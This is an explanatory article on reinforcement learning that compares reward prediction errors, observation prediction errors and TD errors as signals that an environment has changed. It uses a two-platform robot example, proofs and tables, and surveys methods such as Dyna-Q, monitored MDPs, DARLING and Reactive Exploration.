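# Reward prediction error and observation prediction error as separate signals that an environment has changed

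## What an agent predicts and what can change around it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what happens, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many rounds, it learns to act in ways that increase its total reward. Many agents also learn to predict their next observation and reward, and each prediction has an error, the difference between it and what then happens. When an error that used to be small grows and stays large, a likely reason is that the environment has changed. The observation error and the reward error need not grow together. If only the rule for earning rewards changes, observations stay as predictable as before, so an agent that checks only its observation error will miss the change.

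### States, observations, actions and rewards

Suppose an agent steers a small robot with a camera in a room with two platforms, one on the left and one on the right. The agent has two actions, "go left" and "go right". Each moves the robot to the platform on that side, or keeps it there if it is already on it. Each step on the left platform gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. On the right platform, the probability of a reward is 0.1. The agent receives the reward as a number, and the camera image doesn't show it.

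The state is the full situation at a given moment, which here is the platform the robot is standing on. The observation is what the agent sees of the state, here the camera picture, and the action is the button it presses. The dynamics are the rule that determines which state follows from a given state and action. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation and action. Both rules are part of the environment. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In this room, a good policy is to press "go left" every time, which gives an average reward of 0.9 per step.

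An environment's dynamics are $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and its reward function is $r(s,a)$, the expected reward for taking $a$ in $s$. Together they form the one-step model. This notation is standard and appears in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer et al., 2020), a review of work on agents that must keep learning. In the room, "go left" leads to the left platform with probability 1, and $r$ is 0.9 on the left platform and 0.1 on the right, whichever button the agent presses.

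Reward is immediate, but an agent usually cares about the long run. So the theory adds a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and defines the value $V(s)$ of a state as the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state on, given the agent's policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the policy of always going left, the left platform has value $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$ and the right one $0.1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.2$. The right platform's immediate reward is a ninth of the left's, but its value is nearly as high because the robot can reach the left platform with one button press.

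Agents rarely get the state itself. A camera picture can leave out things that matter, and the agent then has to estimate the state from what it has seen so far. (The literature calls this setting a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.) The next observation comes about in two moves: the environment passes to a new state, and then it emits an observation of that state. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the composition as a formula, which for a room with finitely many states reads

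$$P(o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=\sum_{s_{t+1}}\Omega(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\;p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $\Omega$ is the observation function, the rule that turns a state into something the agent can see. The reward function appears nowhere in it.

### World models and reward models

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an agent's actions, but researchers disagree on what the term covers. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models* that in model-based reinforcement learning, where agents plan with a learned model, the term often means a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. Their general definition is a joint prediction of next state, next observation and reward, $p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $\theta$ denotes the learned parameters.

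Other definitions leave out reward. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) finds no consensus on what a world model should predict and defines one as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from one state to the next. For agents built on language models, *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* requires the world model to approximate only the distribution of the next observation in the formula above.

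The term "world model" does not specify whether a model predicts rewards and can therefore be wrong about them. An observation-only model predicts observations, or compressed encodings of them, and never sees a reward. A reward model is a learned function that predicts the immediate reward, and it is called a reward head when it is one output of a larger world model.

### Three prediction errors

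The reward residual is the received reward minus the reward model's prediction. If the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, receives $r_t$, and the model had predicted $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$, the residual is

$$\rho_t = r_t - \hat r(s_t,a_t).$$

A negative residual means that the reward was lower than predicted. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) trains a tabular reward model, which stores one number per state and action. After each step, a fixed fraction of the residual is added to the stored number. If the stored number for the left platform is 0.9 and the fraction is 0.1, a step with no reward gives a residual of −0.9 and lowers the estimate to 0.81. A step with a reward of 1 gives a residual of +0.1 and raises the estimate to 0.91.

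Even a perfect reward model leaves residuals in this room, because the payout is random. On the left platform, the residual is +0.1 nine times in ten and −0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero. A single residual is therefore weak evidence about whether anything has changed.

The observation error is the mismatch between the predicted next observation $\hat o_{t+1}$ and the actual one, for instance the squared distance

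$$\varepsilon_t = \lVert o_{t+1} - \hat o_{t+1} \rVert^2 .$$

The $o$ here may be the raw picture or an encoding of it. *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied et al., 2022) uses an encoding. A network turns each picture into a vector, and a forward model predicts the next vector from the current one and the action. A separate model predicts the reward. The two errors have different scales and no upper limit, so an observation error of 3 isn't comparable to a reward residual of 3, and the method has to weight the errors before adding them into a single exploration bonus.

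Researchers commonly measure observation and reward prediction errors separately when they evaluate a model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test on a simulated walking body in which a world model received the first state and the true actions and predicted eight steps ahead. The paper lists the two errors separately, averaged over five trained models with 100 sequences each. The test measured accuracy on recorded data from an environment that did not change, so it shows that both errors can be measured for one model but not how either would respond to a change.

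Then there is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, which compares successive estimates of long-run value:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the temporal-difference error as the difference between the old value estimate and a one-step improved estimate. This error includes the reward and resembles the reward residual, but it measures something else.

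A robot starts in a hall. On the first step, either a green or a red door opens, with equal chances, and the robot goes through and receives no reward. On the second step, it always receives a reward of 10 in the green room or 0 in the red room, and the round ends. Suppose the robot has learned all of this perfectly and does not discount future rewards. Its reward model predicts 0 in the hall, 10 in the green room and 0 in the red room. Its values are 5 for the hall, 10 for the green room, 0 for the red room and 0 for the end.

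| Step | Reward received | Reward residual | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, green door opens | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 10 − 5 = +5 |
| Green room | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Hall, red door opens | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Red room | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

This environment has not changed and the agent has nothing left to learn, but it still gets a TD error of size 5 in every round. The reward residual is always zero. The TD error in the hall comes from new information, good or bad, about future rewards.

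A little algebra makes the relation exact. If the agent's value estimates agree with its models, so that $V(s_t)$ equals the predicted reward plus the discounted average value of the possible next states, then

$$\delta_t = \underbrace{r_t - \hat r(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{reward residual}} + \gamma\,\bigl(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]\bigr).$$

The second term comes from chance in where the agent ends up, and it can cancel out a real surprise in the reward. Suppose the red door opens and the robot unexpectedly receives 5 immediately. The reward residual is 5, but the TD error is $5 + 0 - 5 = 0$. In the two-platform room, each button always leads to the same place, so the second term is zero and the two errors agree as long as the room stays as the agent learned it.

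The distinction matters for reading the literature because neuroscientists mostly mean the TD error when they write "reward prediction error". In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) state that the brief bursts of dopamine neurons reflect a specific form of reward prediction error, the TD error, though they add that this interpretation is still debated. One of their experiments resembles the example of the hall with the doors. Mice smelled an odour, and on 75% of those trials a pulse of light then stimulated their dopamine fibres in place of a natural reward. With training, dopamine began to rise at the odour, before the stimulation, and to dip when the expected stimulation failed to come. Both effects were small, about 5% of the response to an unannounced drop of water. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, a review of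 such recordings, describes responses to reward-predicting cues as the same in kind as responses to rewards.

The two senses are easy to confuse. *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* gives the full TD formula, including the next-state value, but summarizes it as reward received against reward expected, which describes the reward residual. Conversely, *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "temporal-difference" model of a task in which people choose among three options, but the model's error is just the outcome minus the expected value of the chosen option, with no next-state term. When every trial ends with a single outcome, there is no later value to count, so the TD error equals the reward residual. The practical check on any paper's "prediction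 error" is whether its formula includes $V(s_{t+1})$.

The term "TD error" has two readings, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) traces back to the same 1988 paper. One is the difference between successive predictions, and the other is the difference between a target and a prediction. The 2026 paper finds that the two are not always equal in agents with deep networks.

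### What can change

Steinparz and colleagues sort the changes an agent may face by whether they occur in the rewards, the observations, or the dynamics. Their examples are a goal that moves, a grid world that starts to look different, and a pole-balancing task in which the pole changes length.

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, give a finer list of eight sources of change, including the agent's instructions and the behaviour of whoever produced its demonstrations, and they warn that several can occur at once. They treat action semantics, meaning what an action does, as a separate category. In the notation above, a change in action semantics is a change in the dynamics. If "go left" now leads right, then $p(s' \mid s,a)$ has changed, and the agent cannot tell whether its actions were remapped or the room was mirrored.

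Changes also differ in how they unfold, and Run and Ding distinguish abrupt shifts, gradual drift, and the return of old conditions. For abrupt shifts, *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) numbers the successive regimes, and regime $i$ has dynamics $P_i$ and reward function $R_i$ until the switch at time $T_i$. In this notation, a reward-only change is a switch at which $R_i$ differs from $R_{i-1}$ while the dynamics and the observation function stay the same.

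Such a change can be small and still require very different behavior. Wan and colleagues use a test environment with two end points. Reaching the first gives a reward of 4 initially and later only 1, while reaching the second always gives 2. Nothing else differs, but the best policy changes in almost every state, because the agent should head for the second end point after the change.

Khetarpal and colleagues note that one can also treat the environment as fixed and attribute the apparent change to something the agent cannot see, such as a hidden switch that decides which platform gives a high reward. Both descriptions fit the same room, but the second is useful because it suggests that the switch may flip back, in which case what the agent knew before is worth keeping.

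Now let one of three things happen in the two-platform room, to an agent that has learned to press "go left".

- Change A: the payouts swap. The agent sees the left platform and the same walls as always, and receives a payout on about one step in ten instead of nine in ten.
- Change B: the controls reverse, so that "go left" leads right. The agent sees the right platform where it expected the left one, and receives what the right platform has always paid, about one step in ten.
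- Change C: somebody repaints the walls. The agent sees the left platform in front of walls of an unfamiliar colour, and receives its payout nine steps in ten, as before.

A and B have a published precedent in *Goal-oriented inference of environment from redundant observations* (2023). One of its two test environments keeps the transitions fixed and flips the reward rule every 5,000 trials, so that a situation that gave a reward with probability $p$ now gives one with probability $1-p$. In the room, where the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, flipping them is the same as swapping them. The other environment keeps the reward rule fixed and alternates the transitions.

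Change B counts as a change in dynamics alone only because the reward is defined by the platform under the robot. If the reward were instead defined as given on arrival, depending on where the robot was and which button the agent pressed, the expected reward for "go left" would drop from 0.9 to 0.1 under B, and the reward function would change along with the dynamics. The reward model of Steinparz and colleagues uses this second kind of definition. It takes the current observation and the action, and predicts the reward that comes with the next observation.

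## Which changes each prediction error can show

When the payouts swap in the two-platform room (change A), every picture the agent sees stays the same, so looking harder at the pictures won't help it detect the change. A short proof confirms this and makes explicit the assumptions it needs, which real systems often break.

### Why observations cannot reveal a reward-only change

In one copy of the room the payouts swap at some step $T$, and in a second copy nothing changes. The same agent acts in both, with a fixed policy that ignores rewards and picks each action, perhaps with some randomness, based on the observations and actions so far. A detector monitors the observations and actions and may raise an alarm.

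*Proposition.* Suppose the same fixed policy acts in two environments that have the same starting states, dynamics and observation function but different reward functions. Then every sequence of observations and actions has the same probability in both environments, so a detector that uses only this sequence is equally likely to raise an alarm in either.

*Proof.* Pick any sequence of observations and actions. To get its probability, follow one possible path of hidden states, multiply the probabilities of everything that happens along it, and add up the results over all paths:

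$$P(o_{0:n},a_{0:n-1})=\sum_{s_{0:n}}\mu(s_0)\,\Omega(o_0\mid s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_t\mid o_{0:t},a_{0:t-1})\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\Omega(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states and $\pi$ is the policy. Each step contributes a factor for the action, one for the next state and one for the next picture. None of these factors depends on the reward function, so changing it at any step does not change the sum. The detector's decision depends only on the sequence and possibly on its own randomness, so its chance of raising an alarm does not change either.

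The detector goes off equally often whether or not the payouts swap. If it raises a false alarm in 1% of unchanged runs of 1,000 steps, it also raises an alarm in 1% of the runs where the payouts swapped. If it is made sensitive enough to go off in 30% of the unchanged runs, it goes off in 30% of the changed runs too. A better observation model doesn't help, because its prediction errors are also computed from the sequence.

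The closest published argument to this one concerns rewards that an agent cannot see. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study environments in which a separate mechanism, the monitor, determines at each step whether the agent sees its reward. They call two such environments indistinguishable if they differ only in their reward functions and every trajectory, including any rewards the monitor shows, has the same probability in both. If the monitor never shows a reward, all possible reward functions are indistinguishable. They ask whether an agent can learn the best policy, but the same reasoning applies to whether it can notice a change.

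*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built on DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy inside it. The detector scores each new image by how far it shifts the agent's estimate of the state, which depends on images and past actions. DreamerV2 also predicts rewards, but the score doesn't use those predictions, and the tests kept the trained agent frozen. A frozen agent of this kind would therefore give the same scores before and after a payout swap that changed nothing else.

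Zollicoffer and colleagues define a novelty as a sudden change in visual properties or state transitions, which excludes reward-only changes. They set aside detectors that wait for rewards to deteriorate because an agent may act for a long time before it gets a reward where rewards are rare, and even frequent rewards can take a while to show a decline, by which time it may be too late to recover. These are good reasons not to rely on rewards alone when the physics might change, but they don't apply to a reward-only change, which cannot be detected earlier from observations.

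### How reward information gets into the observations

Many video games print the score on the screen, which makes the reward part of the picture. If the room has a payout counter on its wall, the payout swap is no longer a reward-only change, because the counter is part of the state and the swap alters how the counter changes. A world model trained before the swap expects the counter to go up on nine steps in ten, but now it goes up on one in ten. A detector might still miss this, because if the changing digit covers 20 pixels of a 64-by-64 image, it makes up only about 0.5% of the picture, and ordinary prediction noise could easily hide the error.

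It is usually easier to detect that a visible goal marker has moved, because the move changes a larger patch of the picture. But if the marker's position varied during training, the model may reproduce the new position accurately once it is given the first frame.

Some agents receive the reward as an input. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) discusses agents that pursue several objectives and need to know how much of each they have already collected. In one of its examples, the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. On the second step the agent chooses between the same two rewards, and its score is the smaller of its two totals. An agent that remembers the first reward can always choose the other one and score 4, while an agent that sees only the current state chooses wrongly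 half the time and averages 2.

The input of such an agent therefore contains a running total of past rewards. A world model that predicts this input must also predict the total, and when the reward function changes, its error on the total is the reward residual scaled by the discount. Vamplew and Foale suggest using a learned reward model where the real rewards are unavailable. The running total then follows the old reward function even if the real one changes, so the error in predicting the input no longer shows the change.

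DreamerV2 trains its state encoding partly to predict rewards. If training continues after the payouts swap, the encoding changes to fit the new rewards, so quantities computed from it can change even though the images haven't.

A change in the goal can also alter when an episode (one round of the task) ends. If an episode in the two-platform room ends after ten payouts, an agent that keeps pressing "go left" takes about 11 steps on average to finish one before the swap and 100 after it. A detector with no access to rewards can detect this by counting the steps between restarts. DreamerV2 has an output for episode endings, a discount predictor that estimates whether the episode will continue. If both payouts change but episodes end in the same places, as in the two-end-point test of Wan and colleagues, episode endings don't reveal the change while the agent keeps to its old policy.

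If the agent keeps learning, the swap can raise its observation error indirectly. The agent earns less, tries other things and may enter unfamiliar states, where its observation model predicts badly. The observations alone did not reveal the change, because the agent reached those states by responding to the lower reward.

Unfamiliar states do have this effect. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, compared the predictions of trained DreamerV3-type agents, up to 16 steps ahead, with what then happened. In one test they pushed a simulated lunar lander sideways. By the end, the lander had drifted so far from its usual course that it vanished from the predicted images.

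But when only the reward changes, it can affect the observations only by first changing the agent's behavior. In the formula above, learning replaces the fixed factor $\pi$ with one that depends on the rewards received so far. If the learner does not receive the rewards, that factor is the same in both copies of the room and the proposition holds again. The reward residual averages −0.8 from the first step after the swap, while the observation error can change only after the agent's behavior does.

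Observation prediction error may never rise at all. In the two-platform room, the agent would move to the right platform, which it knows from its early training, and the pictures there are just as predictable. The change would show in its actions instead, as "go right" replaces "go left". Someone who can watch a learning agent but not its rewards could therefore use its actions as a rough sign that the rewards have changed.

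### What the reward signal misses

The same proof shows that the reward residual stays the same if the reward function changes only at states and actions the agent's policy never reaches. If the detector also sees rewards, the product gains one factor per step, the probability of the reward $r_t$ given $s_t$ and $a_t$. This factor differs between the two copies only at states and actions where the reward function has changed.

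Suppose the right platform starts giving a reward of 1 on every step, while the left one still gives it on nine steps in ten. An agent that always goes left keeps getting the rewards it predicts, so its reward prediction errors still average zero, and it keeps earning 0.9 per step when it could earn 1. If the right platform had got worse instead, the agent would also have missed the change, but it would have lost nothing. Failing to detect changes in options it doesn't choose therefore mostly makes the agent miss improvements.

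Changes are harder to detect when they affect only a few entries of the reward function or the dynamics. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) formalizes this case. An agent goes through a series of deployments, and a few entries may change between deployments. The agent knows when a new deployment starts, but not which entries changed or by how much. Neither error will show a changed entry unless the agent samples it.

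The standard examples are mazes from Sutton and Barto's textbook, reprinted in *Worksheet 9* (2019), a course handout. The walls change, so these are changes in dynamics, but they show the sampling problem well. The agent uses Dyna-Q, one of the Dyna methods, which Sutton described in 1990 as learning a world model while acting and planning with it. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

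In the blocking maze, the route the agent uses closes after 1,000 steps. The agent walks into the new wall and stays where it is, although its model predicted that it would move, so an observation error appears immediately. The reward residual is zero because the model predicted no reward for that step and the agent receives none. The agent's total reward stops growing while every reward prediction remains correct, so a monitor that tracks the reward rate can detect the change when one that tracks reward residuals does not.

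In the shortcut maze, a shorter route opens after 3,000 steps and the old one stays open. Both errors stay at zero because everything along the old route happens as predicted. The Dyna-Q agent never found the shortcut. Its model contained a wall there, so more planning only made it less likely to explore that area. Random exploration is also unlikely to find the shortcut. In the textbook's settings for a similar maze, the agent acts at random on one step in ten and has four actions, so it takes any particular step against its preference with probability 0.025. The probability of five such steps in a row is about one in a hundred million.

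Dyna-Q+ addresses this by encouraging the agent to retry actions it has not tried for a long time. During planning, it adds a bonus of $\kappa\sqrt{\tau}$ to the reward for taking an action in a state, where $\tau$ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state and $\kappa$ is a small constant.

In the two-platform room, with the values from before, pressing "go right" once and then returning is worth $0.9 + 0.9 \times 8.2 = 8.28$, against 9 for staying, so the bonus has to make up 0.72. If we count only the bonus for that one press, the agent goes over after about 5,200 steps with $\kappa = 0.01$ and after about 52 with $\kappa = 0.1$. These are the shortest delays one can hope for in noticing an improvement on the right platform. The agent gives up reward on these visits whether or not anything has changed. In the shortcut experiment, the lead of Dyna-Q+ over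 Dyna-Q shrank a little before the shortcut opened, most likely because Dyna-Q+ was still exploring an unchanged maze.

Sparse rewards cause a milder problem. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes them from unobservable rewards because the agent can always see a sparse reward, although it is nearly always zero. Seeing a zero that the model predicted still gives the agent information, but only about that place. If somebody removes the reward at the maze's goal, the agent finds out the next time it gets there, so the delay is roughly the length of the walk. One missing reward is enough because the reward used to be certain. If the reward has moved, finding it can take far longer. In the textbook's 47-state maze, an untrained agent needed about 1,700 steps to reach the goal for the first time.

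### When the agent runs without rewards

All of this assumes that the agent still receives rewards, and after training it often doesn't. Vamplew and Foale note that an agent with a single objective and a fixed policy doesn't need rewards if its environment doesn't change. Collecting them can also be expensive. Their examples include robots that learned to fold clothes or open doors using camera observations, while thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers supplied the rewards. Engineers can leave that equipment behind when they deploy the robot. This works only if the environment stays the same, but without rewards nobody can check whether the reward function has changed.

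Monitored Markov decision processes (Mon-MDPs) are the standard way to describe such cases. The environment always produces a reward, and the monitor determines whether the agent sees the number or a blank. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves. The task stays the same, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. But if she changed her mind about the rewards while away, the agent's records would not show the change.

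If a logging system records missing rewards as 0, the residual for an agent on the left platform will be −0.9 on each step with a missing reward, as if rewards had stopped completely. A monitor should skip those steps and report that it has no reading.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested what agents learn from steps whose reward they don't see. Their simulated robot tends eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It sees its reward on a given step only if it asks, and it loses another 0.2 each time it does. An agent that treated unseen rewards as zero kept asking all the time. An agent that discarded the steps with unseen rewards learned to ask only when it watered. A third agent filled in the unseen rewards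 with a learned reward model and soon stopped asking, which is the best policy in that environment.

An agent that has learned never to ask for its reward has no reward prediction errors, so it would keep watering in the same way if the rewards changed the next day. To detect such a change, it has to ask occasionally. At the current penalty for asking, doing so on one step in fifty would reduce its reward by 0.004 per step on average, which seems small next to a reward of 1 per dry plant.

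A reward model's predictions can't replace missing rewards either. In another experiment, Mohammedalamen and Bowling showed the robot its rewards only in the left half of the room. The reward model generalized well, and the robot watered the plants on the right about as competently as those on the left. They then added four cacti, which give a reward of −1 when watered, to the right half. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although they looked different in its input. Because it never saw a reward there, it had no reward prediction error with which to correct the model.

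Training 500 reward models and choosing actions by the more pessimistic ones made the robot more careful. How often it watered the unfamiliar plant it had watered most fell to about a fifth. This method lets the robot act sensibly without the signal, but it cannot detect a change. Kazemipour and colleagues go further by having their agent assume the lowest possible reward wherever it has tried often enough to see a reward and never has. The agent then avoids hidden penalties but also misses hidden rewards.

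When rewards are visible only some of the time, learning and detecting a change both take proportionally longer. Kazemipour and colleagues prove, for a simple setting with repeated choices among a few options, that if each reward is visible with probability $\rho$, the number of trials needed to find a nearly best option grows as $1/\rho$ for any algorithm. Their theorem is about learning, but the wait for an alarm grows in the same way. If a detector needs ten visible rewards to raise an alarm and the monitor shows one in twenty, the alarm takes about 200 steps.

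### The three changes against the two errors

Under change B, the reward model's residuals still average zero if its input shows the platform under the robot. If the model instead predicts reward from the previous picture and the button, like that of Steinparz and colleagues, its residuals average −0.8.

Domberg and Schildbach predicted rewards along imagined paths, so an error in predicting the robot's position could also cause an error in predicting its reward. Raising gravity by 50% for a simulated walker increased both errors. When they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick, the observation error peaked but the reward error fell slightly. They attribute this to the task's reward function, which made the effect depend on the drone's distance from its next waypoint.

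The table assumes that the agent keeps pressing "go left" and receives its reward on every step, and that no score appears in the picture. The reward model takes as input the platform the robot is actually on.

| Change | Observation error | Reward residual | What would alter the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: payouts swap | Stays as it was | Average falls from 0 to −0.8 | A payout counter in the picture would raise the observation error. Without rewards, neither error shows the change. |
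| B: controls reverse | Rises at once, because the right platform appears where the model expected the left | Average stays at 0 | A reward model that works from the previous picture and the button would show −0.8. |
| C: walls repainted | Rises at once, until the model learns the new colour | Average stays at 0 | A reward model that no longer recognises the platform would make errors although the payouts are the same. |

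## Measuring reward error with a learned reward model

The residuals of 0 and −0.8 in the two-platform room come from a reward model that predicted the payouts correctly before the swap. An agent has to learn such a model from experience, by ordinary regression. The agent records the situation, its action and the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to minimize the squared residuals on those records. If the model stores one number per situation, the best number is the average reward received there. When there are too many situations to list, a neural network can estimate the reward in a new situation from the rewards in similar ones.

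### Choices in computing the error

The simplest measure is the signed residual, and another is its square. If the model outputs a probability for each possible reward, a third option is the surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the reward received. The table gives the averages on the left platform for a model that learned the payout probability of 0.9 and then stopped learning.

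| What the left platform now does | Signed residual | Squared residual | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays nine times in ten, as learned | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Pays one time in ten (the payouts swapped) | −0.8 | 0.73 | 2.08 |
| Pays every time | +0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

All three measures show the swap clearly. But when the platform improves and gives a reward every time, the squared residual and the surprise both fall, so a monitor that only checks for increases misses the change. The signed residual shows this change, but signed residuals can cancel. If an agent spends half its time on each platform, its signed residual after the swap averages −0.8 on the left and +0.8 on the right, which gives an overall average of zero, while the squared residual averages 0.73 on both. The signed residual also misses changes that leave the average reward the same, such as when a platform that always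 gave 0.5 starts giving 0 or 1 with equal probability. A monitor can track both the signed and the squared residual, with separate averages for each situation, using almost no extra computation or memory.

Including the next state in the reward model's input keeps changes in dynamics, such as the reversed controls, out of the reward residual. Some rewards also depend on the past. Suppose a platform gives a reward of 1 on every other step. A model that receives only the picture predicts 0.5 and is off by 0.5 on every step, while a model that also receives the previous reward is always right. If the platform then starts to give the reward at random, half the time, the first model is still off by 0.5 on every step, and only the second model's error changes.

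A drawback of giving the network recent rewards as input is that, if the payouts swapped many times during training, it can learn to infer from those rewards which rule applies. After a new swap, it corrects its prediction within a few steps even without further training, and its residual shrinks although the payouts are still swapped.

The last choice is how to scale the error. A residual of −0.9 means little on a platform that skips one payout in ten, but a lot on one that has never skipped. Scaling divides the residual by the usual size of the error in that situation, which on the first platform is $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$, so the −0.9 becomes −3. Without scaling, errors on the largest rewards dominate. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) studies reward prediction in a simulated desk-tidying task where ordinary rewards typically range from 0 to 10 per step and finishing a subtask gives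 300. A small mistake about when the 300 arrives outweighs hundreds of smaller errors.

The usual error needs a lower limit, because a platform that has never skipped a payout has a usual error of zero. It should also be calculated from data collected before any suspected change. If the monitor keeps recomputing it after the swap, it grows from 0.3 to 0.85, and the average scaled residual goes from −2.7 to −0.9 even though the predictions are just as wrong.

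### Frozen models and models that keep learning

A monitor's designer has to decide whether the reward model should keep learning while the monitor runs. Suppose it keeps updating a running average, like the tabular model of Wan and colleagues, with a learning rate of 0.1. The model predicts 0.9 for the left platform when the payouts swap. After $n$ more visits the average prediction is $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9^n$, so the expected residual on the next visit is $-0.8 \times 0.9^n$.

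| Visits since the swap | Average prediction | Expected residual, learning model | Expected residual, frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | −0.72 | −0.80 |
| 5 | 0.57 | −0.47 | −0.80 |
| 10 | 0.38 | −0.28 | −0.80 |
| 20 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.80 |

The learning model's error halves about every seven visits. Its expected residuals over all future visits sum to −8, which is the change divided by the learning rate. The frozen model accumulates that much in ten visits and continues to accumulate error after that. The learning model's squared residuals fade faster, with their excess over the ordinary 0.09 falling from 0.64 to about 0.08 after ten visits. Checking the learning model's error only once every hundred steps will therefore probably miss the change.

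Small changes are harder to detect with a model that keeps learning. If the left platform's payout probability drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the model's prediction moves by only 0.1, while the randomness of the payouts alone makes it fluctuate by about 0.07 to 0.09, so the change never stands out clearly, however long the monitor waits. With a frozen model, the average residual stays at −0.1, which is three times its standard error after about 144 visits.

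The frozen model has the opposite problem, because it keeps signalling a change long after the agent has adapted to it. If the payouts later swap back, its residuals return to zero even though the agent's reward has just dropped for a second time. Its predictions are also unreliable in places the agent began visiting only after the model was frozen, so a change in behaviour can produce errors unrelated to the reward rule.

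One compromise is to compare a fast running average with a slow one. With learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, the fast estimate is at 0.20 twenty visits after a change, while the slow one is still at 0.75. That gap of 0.55 is much easier to see than a single residual, since the two estimates usually stay within about 0.07 of each other when only chance separates them. The influence of old rewards on the slow estimate also fades eventually, halving about every 69 visits.

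Another solution is to store rewards instead of predicting them. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) keeps a list of past rewards for every combination of state, action and step within the episode. After each new entry, a statistical test compares how well a single average fits the list with how well two averages do, one before and one after some split point. The stored rewards don't adapt to a change as a learned model would, so the evidence of it remains in the list. A separate set of lists records which state came next, and another test uses these to check for changes in dynamics.

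At regular intervals, DARLING chooses actions at random for a whole episode, so that its tests cover actions the agent has stopped choosing. It uses those episodes only for the tests. Across ten benchmark environments, with up to 659 changes on average in 50,000 episodes, agents that used DARLING earned more than the rival methods under every schedule of abrupt changes. But when either test raises an alarm, the agent discards everything it has learned, including whatever is still correct. The comparison also reports only the reward earned, so it doesn't show how often the reward test raised an alarm for reward changes and not for others. DARLING also needs either a small number of states or rewards and dynamics that are linear in known features.

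### Reactive Exploration

Steinparz and colleagues plotted the losses of their observation model and reward model around changes whose timing they controlled. Their method, Reactive Exploration, uses both models' errors to steer the agent towards whatever has changed. The world is a large simulated grid that never resets, and the agent sees a small patch around itself. Green and red items appear at random and equally often. Picking up a green item gives a reward of +1, and picking up a red one gives −1.

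A reward inversion swaps these values but leaves the pictures the same, so only the reward changes. The researchers used four schedules, combining abrupt or gradual inversions with an interval of 1,000,000 or 100,000 steps, in runs of 2,000,000 steps. Two further tests changed what the agent sees every 500,000 steps, one by rotating the picture 90 degrees and the other by giving the background and items new colours.

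The researchers first tested two standard learning algorithms without any error signal. DQN, which learns from a large store of old experience, failed under all four inversion schedules. PPO, which learns only from its latest experience, coped with gradual inversions but did worse with abrupt ones. It mostly recovered from the rotation but failed after the colour swap. DQN recovered from abrupt inversions when the researchers shrank its store and restarted its random exploration at the moment of the change, but an agent usually doesn't know in advance when a change will come.

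Reactive Exploration replaces the reward the agent learns from with a mixture:

$$\tilde r_t = \alpha\,\varepsilon_t + \beta\,\tfrac12\rho_t^2 + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,r_t .$$

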